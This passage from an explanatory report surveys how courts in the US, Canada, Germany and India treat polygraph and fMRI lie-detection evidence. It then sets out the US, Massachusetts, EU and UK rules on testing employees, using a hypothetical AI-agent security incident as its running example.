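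Blanket bans on polygraph evidence were hard to reconcile with such a flexible standard. The federal appeals courts for the Fifth and Ninth Circuits, which cover groups of southern and western states, dropped their bans in 1995 and 1997, and trial judges in New Mexico and Arizona found that particular polygraph tests met the new standard. Jeffrey Bellin, a former federal prosecutor, counted most circuits as having abandoned the ban, and wrote in *The Significance (If Any) for the Federal Criminal Justice System* (2008) that lie detector evidence stood "on the precipice of admissibility".

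It mostly stayed there, because ending the ban only gave each trial judge a choice. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Polygraphs*, a manual page for prosecutors from the late 1990s, lists several ways to persuade a judge to exclude a result:

- Prosecutors can attack the reliability of the polygraph in general or of the particular test. The FBI's polygraph unit offered to help with affidavits and live witnesses, although the FBI makes its own applicants pass the test.
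- They can argue that jurors do not need an expert to tell them whom to believe.
- They can use Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the risk of prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value.
- They can use Rule 608, under which a party may not support a witness's truthful character until the other side has attacked it.

A prosecutor needs to win only one of these arguments. The defendant is then unlikely to win on appeal, because appeal courts overturn the trial judge's decision only if the judge abused their discretion.

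### United States v. Scheffer

Edward Scheffer, an airman in California, volunteered in 1992 to work as an informant on drug investigations. His supervisors warned him that they would sometimes ask for drug and polygraph tests. In April he gave a urine sample, and before anyone knew the result, an Air Force examiner gave him a polygraph test. The examiner saw no deception when Scheffer denied having used drugs since joining the Air Force. The urine contained methamphetamine. At his court-martial, Scheffer testified that he had not knowingly taken the drug, and he offered the polygraph result as support.

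Military Rule 707 barred Scheffer from using his polygraph result. The President had issued the rule in 1991, after a military appeals court held that an accused could try to show that a favourable polygraph result was reliable enough to admit. The rule excludes the result, the examiner's opinion, and any mention that somebody took, refused or offered to take a test. It has no exception for tests that both sides agree to. The military judge applied the rule, and the court-martial convicted Scheffer on all counts and sentenced him to 30 months' confinement. The highest military appeals court then decided by three votes to two that the ban violated his constitutional right to present a defence.

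The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one. In *United States v. Scheffer*, Thomas (1998) wrote that rule-makers may exclude defence evidence unless the exclusion is arbitrary or disproportionate to its purpose. He added that the Court had struck down such rules only where they infringed a weighty interest of the accused. He gave three purposes for the ban and explained why it did not seriously harm Scheffer's defence. A majority of the justices supported only half of this reasoning.

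| Justice Thomas's reasoning | Justices in support |
|---|---|
| Scientists and courts do not agree that the polygraph is reliable | 8 of 9 |
| Judging credibility is the jury's job, and jurors may give the result too much weight | 4 of 9 |
| Disputes about the test would distract from the question of guilt | 4 of 9 |
| The ban did not significantly impair the accused's defence | 8 of 9 |

Thomas cited estimates of the polygraph's accuracy ranging from 87% to little better than a coin toss, and did not decide which was right. He reasoned that because experts were so divided, different jurisdictions could reasonably reach different conclusions, including a ban. He answered the objection that the military itself relied on the polygraph by saying it did so mainly to screen staff, where the consequences were less severe than at a criminal trial.

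His argument about the jury did not depend on how accurate the polygraph is. An expert on fingerprints or DNA tells jurors something they could not know for themselves. In his view, a polygraph examiner only adds another opinion on whether the witness is truthful, which jurors already have to judge. He thought the test's "aura of infallibility" might lead them to stop judging it for themselves. He also expected every case to bring side disputes about the questions, the examiner's competence and possible countermeasures.

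The majority noted that Scheffer had been free to testify in his own defence. Earlier decisions had struck down rules that kept an eyewitness from testifying or the accused from describing the events. Military Rule 707 only stopped Scheffer from calling an expert to say that he was believable.

The reliability argument won a majority because Justice Anthony Kennedy and three colleagues joined that part of the opinion. They thought the ban was constitutional because experts and courts genuinely disagreed about the polygraph's reliability. But Kennedy doubted that a blanket ban was wise, and said that a later case might offer stronger grounds for admitting a test. He saw some tension between the ban and *Daubert*, and thought it inconsistent for the government to use polygraphs in security screening while attacking them in court. He also rejected the argument about the jury's role, since the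 federal rules had long ago stopped excluding expert opinions merely for addressing the question the jury had to decide.

Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that a rule excluding all polygraph tests, however good, was out of proportion to the problems it was meant to solve. Courts admit testimony from eyewitnesses and handwriting experts, and even psychiatric predictions of future violence, and rely on cross-examination to expose the weaknesses. Stevens also argued that the government was in a poor position to complain about Scheffer's test because it had chosen the examiner, the equipment and the questions. He wrote that the result was evidence of an innocent state of mind only days after the urine test, which made it more than a character reference.

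Stevens added that the polygraph wrongly fails innocent people more often than it wrongly passes guilty ones, so a pass deserves more trust than a failure. That is true only if few guilty people pass, but countermeasures and repeated private tests could easily help more of them pass. Scheffer had taken the government's own test, so repeated private testing was not an issue in his case.

In *Scheffer*, the Court held that the Constitution permits a ban on polygraph evidence. It did not require one, so other jurisdictions remain free to admit the evidence. Five of the nine justices disagreed with the lead opinion's argument about the jury's role.

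Shniderman (2012), in *You Can't Handle the Truth*, supports Stevens's complaint of a double standard. He compared the reasons courts give for excluding lie detection with their treatment of fingerprints, bite marks and handwriting, and found that the same reasons would apply at least as well to those. He suspects that it matters who offers the evidence, since criminal defendants usually lose when prosecutors challenge their experts. In *Frye*, *Scheffer* and several of the cases described below, the accused wanted the result admitted. A less suspicious explanation is that defence lawyers disclose only the tests their clients pass, but this doesn't fit *Scheffer*. Even if there is a double standard, courts could equally resolve it by being stricter about bite marks instead of more lenient about polygraphs.

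### Tests that both sides agree to

The oldest way to get polygraph results admitted where they would otherwise be excluded is a stipulation, an agreement the parties make before anyone takes the test. California's evidence code bars polygraph results in criminal proceedings unless the parties stipulate to them, while Oregon's Supreme Court excludes them even with a stipulation.

The main advantage of an agreement is that both sides accept the risk of an unfavorable result, so a defendant who fails the test cannot hide it. If they also settle the questions and the examiner in advance, there is less to argue about at trial. The Oregon position makes sense if the objection is that the test is unreliable or that the jury should judge credibility, because the parties' agreement solves neither problem.

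The most influential federal decision to go further came from the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. A grand jury was investigating whether waste disposal firms in South Florida had agreed not to compete. Julio Piccinonna, who had worked in the business there for more than 25 years, testified that he had never heard of such an agreement. Other witnesses implicated him, and prosecutors charged him with perjury. He proposed a polygraph test that both sides would accept, but the government refused. He took one anyway, and his lawyers said it showed his testimony was true. The trial judge excluded the result under the circuit's ban, and the jury convicted him on two counts.

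The full appeals court then abandoned the ban, four years before *Daubert*. Fay (1989), in *United States v. Piccinonna*, pointed to better equipment, better training and heavy use by the government, and found no evidence that the test unduly sways juries. The court allowed polygraph evidence in two situations:

1. Both sides agree in advance on the circumstances of the test, including the questions and the examiner, and on the purpose for which they may use the result.
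2. One side wants to support or attack the testimony of a witness at trial. It must give notice, and the other side must have a reasonable chance to have its own examiner test the witness on substantially the same questions. The ordinary rules on attacking and supporting witnesses also apply, so a pass can't come in until someone has challenged the witness's credibility.

In the second situation, a party could use a failed test to challenge a witness's credibility, but not as direct proof of what happened. Fay found no case in which a court had admitted a result as direct proof without an agreement. Four judges dissented in part. They accepted admitting results by agreement, but did not believe that scientists accepted the polygraph as a reliable lie detector.

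The decision allows less polygraph evidence than it seems to, because the trial judge may still exclude the result on any other ground. In a later case, *United States v. Gilliard*, the defendant offered a test by Honts. According to the Eleventh Circuit, the trial judge went through the *Piccinonna* conditions and then excluded the test under both Rule 702 and Rule 403, and the jury convicted Gilliard on all 102 counts.

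### New Mexico

New Mexico is the exception among the states. In *State v. Dorsey* (1975), its Supreme Court stopped requiring the parties to agree before polygraph results could be admitted, and in 1983 it adopted a detailed rule, Rule 11-707. The examiner needs at least five years' experience or equivalent training, and recent continuing education. The test must include at least two relevant questions and three charts, the examiner must score it numerically, and both the interview and the test must be recorded in full.

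The New Mexico Supreme Court's *N.M. R. Evid. 11-707* (1983) also covers private tests arranged by one side. Nobody can compel a witness to take a first polygraph. But once one side announces that it will use a witness's test, the judge may order a second test by the other side. If the witness refuses, the first test cannot be used as evidence.

Prosecutors tried to have the rule repealed in 2003. A trial judge held a seven-day hearing at which Honts testified for the defendants and Iacono for the state. The judge found the polygraph too unreliable to admit. The state's Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Minzner (2004), in *Lee v. Martinez*, went through the *Daubert* considerations one at a time, relying heavily on the National Research Council's review:

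- Testing: the polygraph has no complete theory behind it, but it doesn't need one. By citing studies in which the test had failed, the state had conceded that researchers can test it.
- Peer review: good journals had published a sizable number of studies. That they disagreed affected the weight of the evidence and not its admissibility.
- Error rate: the studies showed accuracy well above chance, and opponents could raise doubts about real cases in cross-examination.
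- Standards: Rule 11-707 and the American Polygraph Association's standards were enough.
- General acceptance: surveys of psychologists conflicted. In two, about 60% called the polygraph a useful diagnostic tool when considered with other information. In Iacono's, only 36% of one group and 30% of another thought the comparison question test had a sound theoretical basis. The court gave this consideration little weight.

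The state also argued that nobody can say how reliable a pass is without knowing what share of examinees lie. Minzner answered with an example in which only 10 of 100 people are truthful and the test is 90% accurate. Nine truthful people and nine liars pass, so a pass is right only half the time. But it raises the probability that the person is truthful from 10% to 50%, which makes it relevant evidence. The reasoning is sound even though 90% is generous. With the error rates from the National Research Council's example, a pass would still raise the probability from 10% to about 32%.

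It is less clear whether jurors can make that adjustment when even the experts don't know the error rate in real cases. The New Mexico court trusted them to do it, and held that courts should resolve doubts about scientific evidence in favour of admission. By contrast, the federal rule now puts the burden on the party offering the expert. The New Mexico court also thought it unfair that officials who used the polygraph to decide whom to arrest or prosecute should oppose it when an accused person passed. Trial judges in New Mexico may still exclude a result in a particular case, but not because they distrust polygraphs in general. The decision covers only the comparison question test.

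### What people say during a test

Exclusion usually covers the polygraph result but not what the examinee says. Military Rule 707 expressly allows statements made during a test if they are otherwise admissible, and the U.S. Department of Justice told its prosecutors that voluntary incriminating statements can likewise be admitted in federal court. If the engineer failed a test and then admitted knowing about the internet connection, the jury could hear the admission without learning the test result.

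Courts sometimes admit polygraph evidence to explain other events in a case. If a defendant claims that the police forced a confession, some federal courts let the prosecution respond by describing the polygraph session. One appeals court allowed evidence of a failed test to explain why a detective had not investigated more thoroughly. In both situations, jurors have the difficult task of using the test to understand what happened without treating it as proof of a lie.

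In *State v. Stevens* (Yohalem, 2025), New Mexico police investigating child abuse had questioned the defendant after a polygraph, and prosecutors wanted to use the interrogation but not the test result. Despite the state's detailed rule on polygraph evidence, its Court of Appeals held that prosecutors did not first have to collect and hand over the test's recording and raw data. Without those records, a defendant may have trouble showing how the test led to the later answers.

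Excluding polygraph results from trial can also reduce what the other side learns. In *Wood v. Bartholomew* (1995), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in Washington state had not violated their duty to disclose evidence by withholding a witness's failed polygraph result. The defence could not have mentioned the result at trial, so disclosure could not have directly affected the outcome. The Justice Department still advised federal prosecutors to disclose such results, because many federal courts no longer banned them.

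### Canada, Germany and India

The Supreme Court of Canada excluded polygraph results in *R. v. Béland* (1987) without deciding whether they were accurate. Two men on trial for conspiracy to commit robbery denied an accomplice's account and offered to take the test. Justice William McIntyre, writing for the majority, held that admitting the results would break several ordinary rules of evidence. A party may not call one witness merely to vouch for another, or prove that a witness told the same story before the trial. An expert may not testify on something jurors can judge for themselves, such as whether to believe a witness. McIntyre wrote that even a significant error rate would not be enough by itself to exclude the polygraph. He thought the test would delay and complicate the trial without doing anything the trial did not already do. An improved polygraph would therefore face the same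 objections in Canada. Canadian police can still use the test in interrogations, and in *R. v. Oickle* (2000) the same court upheld the use of a confession that followed a failed test.

German law moved in the opposite direction, from objections of principle to objections about accuracy. In 1954 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest criminal court, ruled out the polygraph even for defendants who consented. The judges reasoned that the test violated human dignity because it recorded involuntary bodily reactions and so bypassed the freedom of the accused to decide what to reveal. In 1998 the court gave up that view for people who volunteer, but it still excluded the results because it considered the comparison question test wholly unsuitable as evidence. It reached the same conclusion about the concealed information test, at least by the time of trial, because a defendant has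 usually learned the details of the crime from the proceedings by then.

In India the main issue was whether police could compel people to take the tests. *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010) combined appeals about three techniques that police had used on suspects and witnesses without their consent: the polygraph, interrogation under sedating drugs, and a test of the brain's electrical response to details of a crime. The Supreme Court of India held that compulsory use of any of them violates the right against self-incrimination and the right to personal liberty. The judges treated a person's reaction to a question as a form of testimony because it reveals what the person knows, whereas a blood sample or fingerprint is physical material for comparison. Volunteers may take the tests with safeguards, but the results are still not admissible as evidence because the person has no conscious control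 over the responses. Anything the police discover with the help of a voluntary test, such as a hidden weapon, may be admissible.

### The same reasoning applied to brain scans

Lorne Semrau, a psychologist in the United States, ran two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors accused him of billing public insurance for more expensive services than his psychiatrists had recorded. He said the billing codes were confusing and he had acted in good faith. To support this defense, his lawyer sought help from Steven Laken, who headed a company selling lie detection by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a brain scan that tracks changes in blood oxygen.

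Laken scanned Semrau twice on one morning in December 2009. The first scan, on the main billing charges, showed no deception, but the second, on a separate set of charges, did. Semrau had complained of tiredness, so Laken repeated the second test two weeks later with shorter questions, and the result was then "not deceptive". Laken's report described such a finding as 100% accurate. But he also testified that the method wrongly classifies honest people as liars around 60 to 70% of the time, and in one study it had misclassified about 19 out of 20 honest people.

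In *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Stranch, 2012), the Sixth Circuit appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the brain scans. It described its ruling as the first of its kind in any criminal case in the country. The court first applied Rule 702. Researchers had tested the method only on volunteers in staged thefts and similar exercises, so nobody knew its error rate for a person facing prison. The volunteers were 18 to 50 years old, while Semrau was 63. None of the studies had used a third scan to settle a disagreement between the first two. If most honest people fail the test, an examiner can explain away any failure and keep testing until the client passes.

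The court also excluded the scans under Rule 403. The prosecution had not known about the test, so Semrau risked nothing by taking it. The method could indicate only that his answers were truthful overall, and Laken conceded that Semrau might have lied on some of the most important questions. An overall result was little use to jurors who had to decide on dozens of separate bills. The jury convicted him on three counts and acquitted him on nearly all the others.

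Stranch also quoted the warning in *Scheffer* about an "aura of infallibility", although only four justices had joined that part of the opinion. In a footnote, her court nevertheless accepted that fMRI, or some method not yet invented, might one day be reliable enough to admit. A Canadian judge following *Béland* could not easily leave that possibility open.

### The hearsay objection

Bellin argued that the hearsay rule would be the main obstacle to an accurate lie detector in federal court, and that judges and scholars had largely ignored this problem. Hearsay is a statement someone made outside the courtroom that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. Courts usually exclude it, partly because the other side could not cross-examine the speaker at the time.

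Suppose the engineer says "No, I didn't know" during the examination and passes, and the examiner then testifies in court that the answer was truthful. This testimony helps the engineer only if the jury accepts the earlier answer as true, so it relies on hearsay. A more accurate detector would not remove this problem. The hearsay objection is weaker for a failed test, because the party offering the result wants the jury to believe the answer was false.

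In almost all cases, according to Bellin, the only hearsay exception that could admit the examinee's statement is Rule 807, which is rarely used and applies to trustworthy statements that no other exception covers. It requires the statement to be more useful on the point than any other evidence the party could reasonably obtain. An engineer who can testify would have to explain why an answer given in the examination is better evidence than the same answer under oath. The federal rules are essentially the same in civil trials, so the problem would also arise if the hacked company sued the developer.

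### The reasons for exclusion

Courts often give several of these reasons together, but they are distinct, and a new detector might overcome one without affecting the others.

1. Unreliability. This is the basis of *Frye*, of the majority in *Scheffer*, of the Rule 702 ruling in *Semrau* and of the German decision of 1998. *Lee v. Martinez* rejected it as a ground for a general ban, and *Béland* did not rely on it.
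2. The jury's role in judging credibility. *Béland* rests largely on this, and four justices accepted it in *Scheffer*. It applies to an accurate detector as much as to a poor one.
3. Undue weight. The fear is that jurors will believe the machine too readily, which is a claim about how people behave and could turn out to be wrong. The same four justices relied on it in *Scheffer*, and it contributed to the Rule 403 ruling in *Semrau*. *Piccinonna* found no good evidence for it. Connecticut's Supreme Court kept its ban in *State v. Porter* (1997) on the related ground that the prejudice outweighs the value of the evidence, even assuming that the polygraph meets the *Daubert* standard.
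4. Side disputes. Four justices in *Scheffer* and the majority in *Béland* worried about the time that arguments over the test would take. Stevens replied that every expert witness causes such arguments.
5. Hearsay. *Béland* relied on a closely related rule against repeating a witness's earlier statements. None of the American decisions described here rests on hearsay, so Bellin's objection remains largely untried.
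6. Compulsion or dignity. *Selvi* rests on compulsion and the German decision of 1954 on dignity. In *Frye*, *Scheffer*, *Piccinonna*, *Lee v. Martinez* and *Semrau*, the defendants wanted the court to see their results, so the judges did not have to decide whether anyone could force a person to take the test.

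## Deciding whether developers, employees or users may be tested

Unlike those court cases, an incident inquiry usually starts with a company that wants to test an engineer who would rather not be tested. Whether the company may even ask for a test depends on who employs the engineer, where the engineer works and what the instrument measures. Laws on such tests protect users much less, because legislators wrote most of them for the workplace.

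### What the American ban covers

The U.S. *Employee Polygraph Protection Act* (1988) defines a lie detector as a polygraph, a voice stress analyser or "any other similar device" used to give a diagnostic opinion on a person's honesty. It bars private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that an employee or job applicant take a lie detector test. Employers also may not use, accept or ask about the results of a test, or punish anyone for refusing or failing one.

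The Act bars a company from accepting test results, even a pass from a test that an engineer arranged privately. A consent form doesn't exempt the company, because employees can waive their rights under the Act only in a written settlement of a pending complaint or lawsuit.

The Department of Labor's regulations (eCFR, *Subpart A—General*) go further on voice analysis. They count a system that analyses voice stress as a lie detector even if it gives no opinion on honesty, so a vendor can't escape the ban by reporting only "tension". Whether any other device counts depends on its purpose. Face software that labels an engineer "fearful" is probably a lie detector if an investigator uses the label to judge the engineer's honesty, which would almost certainly happen in an incident inquiry.

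Neither the Act nor the regulations mention AI, so a developer could argue that a program running on an ordinary webcam is not a "similar device". The argument looks weak, since the definition covers electrical devices whose results are used to judge honesty. A text classifier is a harder case because the regulations, which date from 1991, exclude written and oral "honesty" tests, including machine-scored ones. That exclusion was meant for questionnaires, but a company might claim it for software that scores an engineer's written account of the incident.

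Employers also may not bluff by connecting an employee to a machine that nobody intends to read, leaving a polygraph in the interview room, or hinting that the interviewer might use it. People in the Oklahoma jail may have been more truthful because they believed the voice software could detect lies, but a private employer can't lawfully use that effect.

A company that reports the break-in to the police may let them test the engineer on its premises or during working hours. It may not pay for the test, run it for the police or learn the result. The ban also covers anyone acting "directly or indirectly in the interest of an employer", which probably includes a law firm or outside evaluator the company hires to run the inquiry.

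### The exemption for investigations

The Act has one exemption that an AI developer might use, which lets an employer ask an employee to take a polygraph test during an investigation of a loss to its business. This exemption permits only "a polygraph test", whereas the exemptions for federal security work permit "any lie detector test". The regulations in eCFR's *Subpart B—Exemptions* likewise allow a polygraph "but no other type of lie detector test" in these investigations.

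Under the Act, a polygraph must record changes in circulation, breathing and the skin's electrical activity continuously and at the same time. AI voice or face analysis, eye trackers and cameras that estimate the pulse from skin colour don't do this, so using them remains illegal even if the company meets every other condition. Software that scores an ordinary polygraph chart appears to be lawful, because the instrument still fits the definition and the Act doesn't specify how the examiner must analyse the chart.

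To request a polygraph test, the employer must meet four main conditions:

1. The investigation concerns a specific incident that caused economic loss or injury to the employer's own business, such as theft, sabotage or the misappropriation of trade secrets.
2. The employee had access to the property under investigation, meaning an opportunity to cause the loss or help someone else cause it. Property includes security codes and computer data.
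3. The employer has a reasonable suspicion that this particular employee was involved.
4. The employee receives a signed statement at least 48 hours beforehand, not counting weekends and holidays. It must describe the incident, the employee's access and the grounds for suspicion in detail.

Many AI accidents would fail the first condition. The regulations exclude losses from unintentional or lawful conduct, such as a truck accident or a routine cash shortage. If the engineer forgot to disconnect the test environment from the internet, the company may not request a polygraph test, however much the break-in cost. The loss might qualify if the engineer left the connection open on purpose. But the company needs evidence of deliberate wrongdoing before it can request the test, and it wants the test because it doesn't know whether the engineer acted deliberately.

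The loss must also be the employer's. When an agent breaks into another firm's system, the most obvious victim is that firm, and under the regulations an injury to a client counts only if the employer had custody of the property or was responsible for managing or protecting it. The developer could instead claim an indirect loss by arguing that someone used its business to commit a crime, as in the regulations' examples of money laundering and smuggling in company vehicles. That would cover an employee who deliberately set the agent on a target, but not one who misconfigured a test. The fear of losing a contract wouldn't be enough, because an indirect loss must be actual rather than threatened.

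The exemption suits much better a theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An employee who copies the weights for a competitor has taken obviously valuable proprietary data, and access logs may show who could have done it.

Access alone doesn't establish reasonable suspicion, unless only one person had it and the employer has ruled out other explanations. In the regulations' example, an employee whose job is to open a safe no earlier than nine o'clock opens it at half past seven, and a piece of jewellery disappears. The unusual time can justify suspicion, but not if the employer had asked for the jewellery at half past seven. Contradictions also count towards reasonable suspicion. Suppose the engineer says nobody knew about the internet connection, and investigators then find a message in which the engineer asked a colleague about it. That would probably be enough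 to suspect the engineer, but not the other people who could log in.

This condition rules out the company-wide test of 5,000 employees, in which almost everyone who failed would have been honest. The Act requires evidence against a particular person before a test, so in effect it requires higher prior odds, though it doesn't specify a number.

### Running the test and acting on the result

eCFR's *Subpart C—Restrictions on Polygraph Usage Under Exemptions* also sets out the Act's rules for conducting the examination. The engineer may stop at any time, consult a lawyer before each phase and read every question in advance. The examiner may not ask about religion, politics, racial opinions, sexual behaviour or union activity, which also limits the choice of comparison questions. The test may not go ahead if a doctor provides written evidence that a condition or treatment might cause abnormal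 responses. Each session must last at least 90 minutes unless the examinee stops it, and an examiner may conduct no more than five in a day.

If the engineer fails or refuses the test, the company may not dismiss or discipline them on that basis "without additional supporting evidence". This protects the engineer less than it appears to, because the company must already have evidence of access and evidence supporting its reasonable suspicion before it requests the test, and together these count as the additional evidence.

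Reasonable suspicion may also mean a probability well below 50%. Suppose the evidence on file implies a 30% chance that the engineer was involved. With a likelihood ratio of 5, a failed test raises this to 68%. With a ratio of 2, it rises to only 46%, and the company would be dismissing someone more likely innocent than guilty. An admission is different because the company can check it against the logs. Before taking any action, the employer must interview the engineer again and give them the examiner's conclusions, the questions and the complete charts, so they can ask another expert to score the charts.

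The employer may disclose test information only to the engineer, to anyone the engineer names in writing, or to a court, agency, arbitrator or mediator under a court order. The one exception is that it may tell a government agency about an admission of criminal conduct. A regulator who wants the polygraph chart therefore needs a court order or the engineer's written permission, and a developer can't volunteer its employees' passed tests as evidence of their honesty without that permission or an order.

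An employer that misses any of the requirements loses the exemption. Employees can sue within three years for reinstatement, lost pay and legal costs. Congress set the maximum civil penalty at $10,000, and the government has since raised it for inflation.

### Government employers and their contractors

The 1988 Act doesn't apply to federal, state or local governments when they test their own staff. If the engineer worked for a government AI laboratory, the Act would not restrict the test, though other laws might. Merely buying services from an AI company doesn't give a government the same freedom to test that company's employees.

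The federal government has a narrower power over some private workers. For counterintelligence purposes, it may give any lie detector test to employees of Defense Department contractors and to people working on FBI contracts or the Energy Department's atomic defence contracts. A similar exemption covers contractors' staff whose duties involve top secret information. If an AI developer has a defence contract, federal agents may therefore be able to use a voice analyser on its engineer, but the developer may not run the test itself.

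The regulations define counterintelligence as protection against espionage, sabotage, terrorism and similar acts on behalf of a government, organisation or person. Investigating a suspected theft of model weights for a foreign state would fit this definition, but investigating an accidental internet connection would not. The Act's two other exemptions for private employers, which cover hiring by certain security firms and companies that handle controlled drugs, would not normally apply to an AI developer.

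The Pentagon is making more use of its freedom to polygraph its staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described a proposal for random tests of headquarters staff with access to classified information. According to a *New York Times* report summarized in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026), investigators tested about 50 military and civilian members of the Joint Staff in August 2026 over leaks to journalists. The leaks included details of a munitions shortage caused by the Iran war.

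CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026) reports that several dozen people were tested, and cites two sources who said nobody had failed the questions about leaking. This is surprising because, in the National Research Council's example, the test fails 16% of honest people. At that rate, about eight of 50 honest officials would fail, and the chance that none would is roughly one in 6,000 if the errors are independent. The examiners probably used a much more lenient cut-off, or cleared people after further questioning. Either would also make it easier for a leaker to pass.

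The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out background checks for the federal government, wants to modernise the polygraph test. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*, reports that the agency has requested $30.3 million over five years, starting with $6.42 million in 2027. Congress had not approved the money when the report was published in September. The programme, Polygraph Next, would develop contactless sensors and software to score their readings. The agency wants to use these tools to vet staff and detect insider threats.

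In 2023 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose two companies to build prototypes of such sensors. Presage Technologies says it can measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, and Altec Research's device tracks head movement, facial skin temperature and pore activity. If the Presage system measured only heart and breathing rates, a private employer could not use it under the investigation exemption, because a legal polygraph must also record the skin's electrical activity.

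*Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) quotes an agency statement that the current research excludes some of the more contentious AI methods: generative AI, large language models, facial action coding, micro-expression analysis and voice analysis. The agency said it would keep monitoring them for possible later use. It did not address other models that, according to declassified slides, researchers had been developing to find "deceptive speech" patterns in spoken and written language, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon is still working on text-based lie detection.

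### Stricter state law and Baker v. CVS

State laws and union agreements can restrict polygraph tests more than the federal Act does. If a state bans all polygraph tests in private employment, an employer there can't use the federal exemption for investigations.

Massachusetts has one of the broadest statutes. It forbids employers to ask an employee or applicant to take a lie detector test, and it has no exemption for a company's own investigation, though it allows for police tests in criminal cases. Its definition of a lie detector test covers any device, mechanism, instrument or written examination used to help detect deception or judge honesty. The federal ban doesn't cover written examinations, so an employer that uses software to score an engineer's written statement for honesty runs a much greater legal risk under Massachusetts law than under federal law.

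The statute also requires employers to include a notice about the ban in job applications, which led to the best-known case about AI. Brendan Baker applied for a supply chain job at the pharmacy company CVS in January 2021 and recorded a video interview on the HireVue platform. According to HR Dive, he later learned that HireVue had analysed his face with technology from the company Affectiva. Law and the Workplace's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* (2025) reports that the platform allegedly scored applicants on qualities including "reliability, honesty, and integrity". CVS did not hire him. In his *Second Amended Complaint*, Baker said he would not have taken part if he had known the interview was a lie detector test.

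CVS asked the federal court to dismiss the claim about the missing notice, arguing that the statute gave applicants no right to sue over a notice and that Baker had suffered no harm. Judge Patti Saris refused in February 2024 (New England Biz Law Update, 2024). JD Supra's *Compliance Check* explains that she accepted an "informational injury" as harm, because without the notice Baker could not make an informed choice about whether to take part.

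The judge decided only that the claim could succeed if the plaintiff's allegations were true. The parties then settled confidentially, so the case produced no final decision on whether AI scoring of a video interview is a lie detector test. Still, the ruling encouraged others to sue, and Morgan Lewis' *Class Action Litigation Over Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute Surges* (2025) advised employers to check whether any of their screening methods might fit the definition. It also recommended putting the notice in applications for remote jobs that someone in Massachusetts might fill. AI developers often hire remotely, so they should find out where each employee works before choosing a test.

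HireVue was selling an interview platform and did not call it a lie detector, so a company that buys software to assess "credibility" or "integrity" for an incident inquiry can face the same claim.

### The European Union's ban on emotion recognition at work

In the EU, Article 5 of the AI Act bans using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, but the Act doesn't ban lie detectors as such. Article 5's bans have applied since 2 February 2025 (Afroze, *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*). An employer that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act can also apply to an American developer that uses AI to test staff in its Dublin office, or uses the AI's output there.

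The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the banned practices interpret the safety exception narrowly. It covers protecting life and health, for example, but not protecting property against theft or fraud. An AI company could not rely on the exception merely because the incident involved computer security. The guidelines also treat job applicants as part of the workplace.

It is less clear whether the ban covers lie detectors. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers inferring either emotions or intentions from biometric data, but the ban mentions only emotions. A vendor could argue that its product detects an intention to deceive without inferring emotions. That argument would fail for a product that looks for stress or fear and treats it as a sign of lying, because the product infers an emotion. It might work for an eye tracker trained directly on true and false answers. That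 tracker would probably still meet the wider definition, and the Act classifies systems that meet it as high-risk where it doesn't ban them.

Biometric data here means data from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice or typing rhythm. The wording of a typed message isn't biometric data, so the Commission's guidelines leave ordinary sentiment analysis of text outside the ban. An employer in Dublin may not use software to infer anger from an engineer's voice on a recorded call, but the AI Act doesn't stop it from analysing the wording of the engineer's emails. Data protection law still applies to the emails.

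The Act restricts police and border authorities less. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that police use "as polygraphs or similar tools", and another entry covers the same tools in migration, asylum and border control. The list doesn't authorise these tools, which still need a basis in other EU or national law. Afroze details the requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, checks on training data, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. An investigator who receives a reading from a European police force could ask for the logs and documentation before deciding how far to trust it.

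These high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. When Afroze wrote in May, EU negotiators were considering delaying some of them to 2027 but had not adopted the change. Anyone relying on the duties should therefore check which date applies to the system in question. The delay does not affect the workplace ban. The Act does not cover traditional polygraphs that use no AI, and national law determines who may use them.

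### Testing offenders in Britain

England and Wales allow compulsory polygraph tests in the supervision of people released from prison. Under the Offender Management Act 2007, a sex offender's release conditions can include regular tests, and legislation in 2021 extended the power to terrorist offenders and some domestic abusers. The tests help probation officers decide whether someone is keeping to the conditions and what to look into next.

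Officials can send people back to prison for refusing a polygraph test, trying to cheat on it or disclosing that they broke a condition of their release, but they don't do so merely because someone fails. Failing may still lead to closer supervision, so the result can have consequences without reaching a court.

Section 30 of the 2007 Act bars prosecutors from using an offender's physiological responses, or anything the offender said during the session, in criminal proceedings against that offender. British police can still follow up what the offender disclosed and look for independent evidence. American courts usually exclude the chart but may admit a voluntary confession.

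The British rule has an advantage for an incident inquiry, because people have less reason to stay silent if their answers can't be used to convict them. The drawback is that the jury won't hear a confession even if it is true. Britain has no equivalent of the American ban on polygraph tests by private employers, though employment and data protection law limit how a company can use them. The 2007 Act gives no one power to test an engineer who isn't under this kind of supervision.

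### One incident, two requests

Suppose the AI company in the hypothetical break-in has staff in Austin, Boston and Dublin. It wants to run voice analysis on recordings of its interviews with 12 engineers, and emotion analysis on the chat logs of the user who set the task, a customer in Germany. It is also considering giving one engineer a traditional polygraph test, and analyzing the user's recorded voice messages if the chat logs don't help.

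| Proposed test | US federal polygraph law | Massachusetts lie detector law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice analysis of staff | Banned | Banned if used to judge honesty | Banned if it infers emotion |
| Traditional polygraph for one engineer | Allowed only under the investigation exemption | Banned | Does not apply |
| Emotion analysis of the user's typed messages | Does not apply | Does not apply | Outside the ban |
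| Emotion analysis of the user's voice messages | Does not apply | Does not apply | Allowed with high-risk duties |

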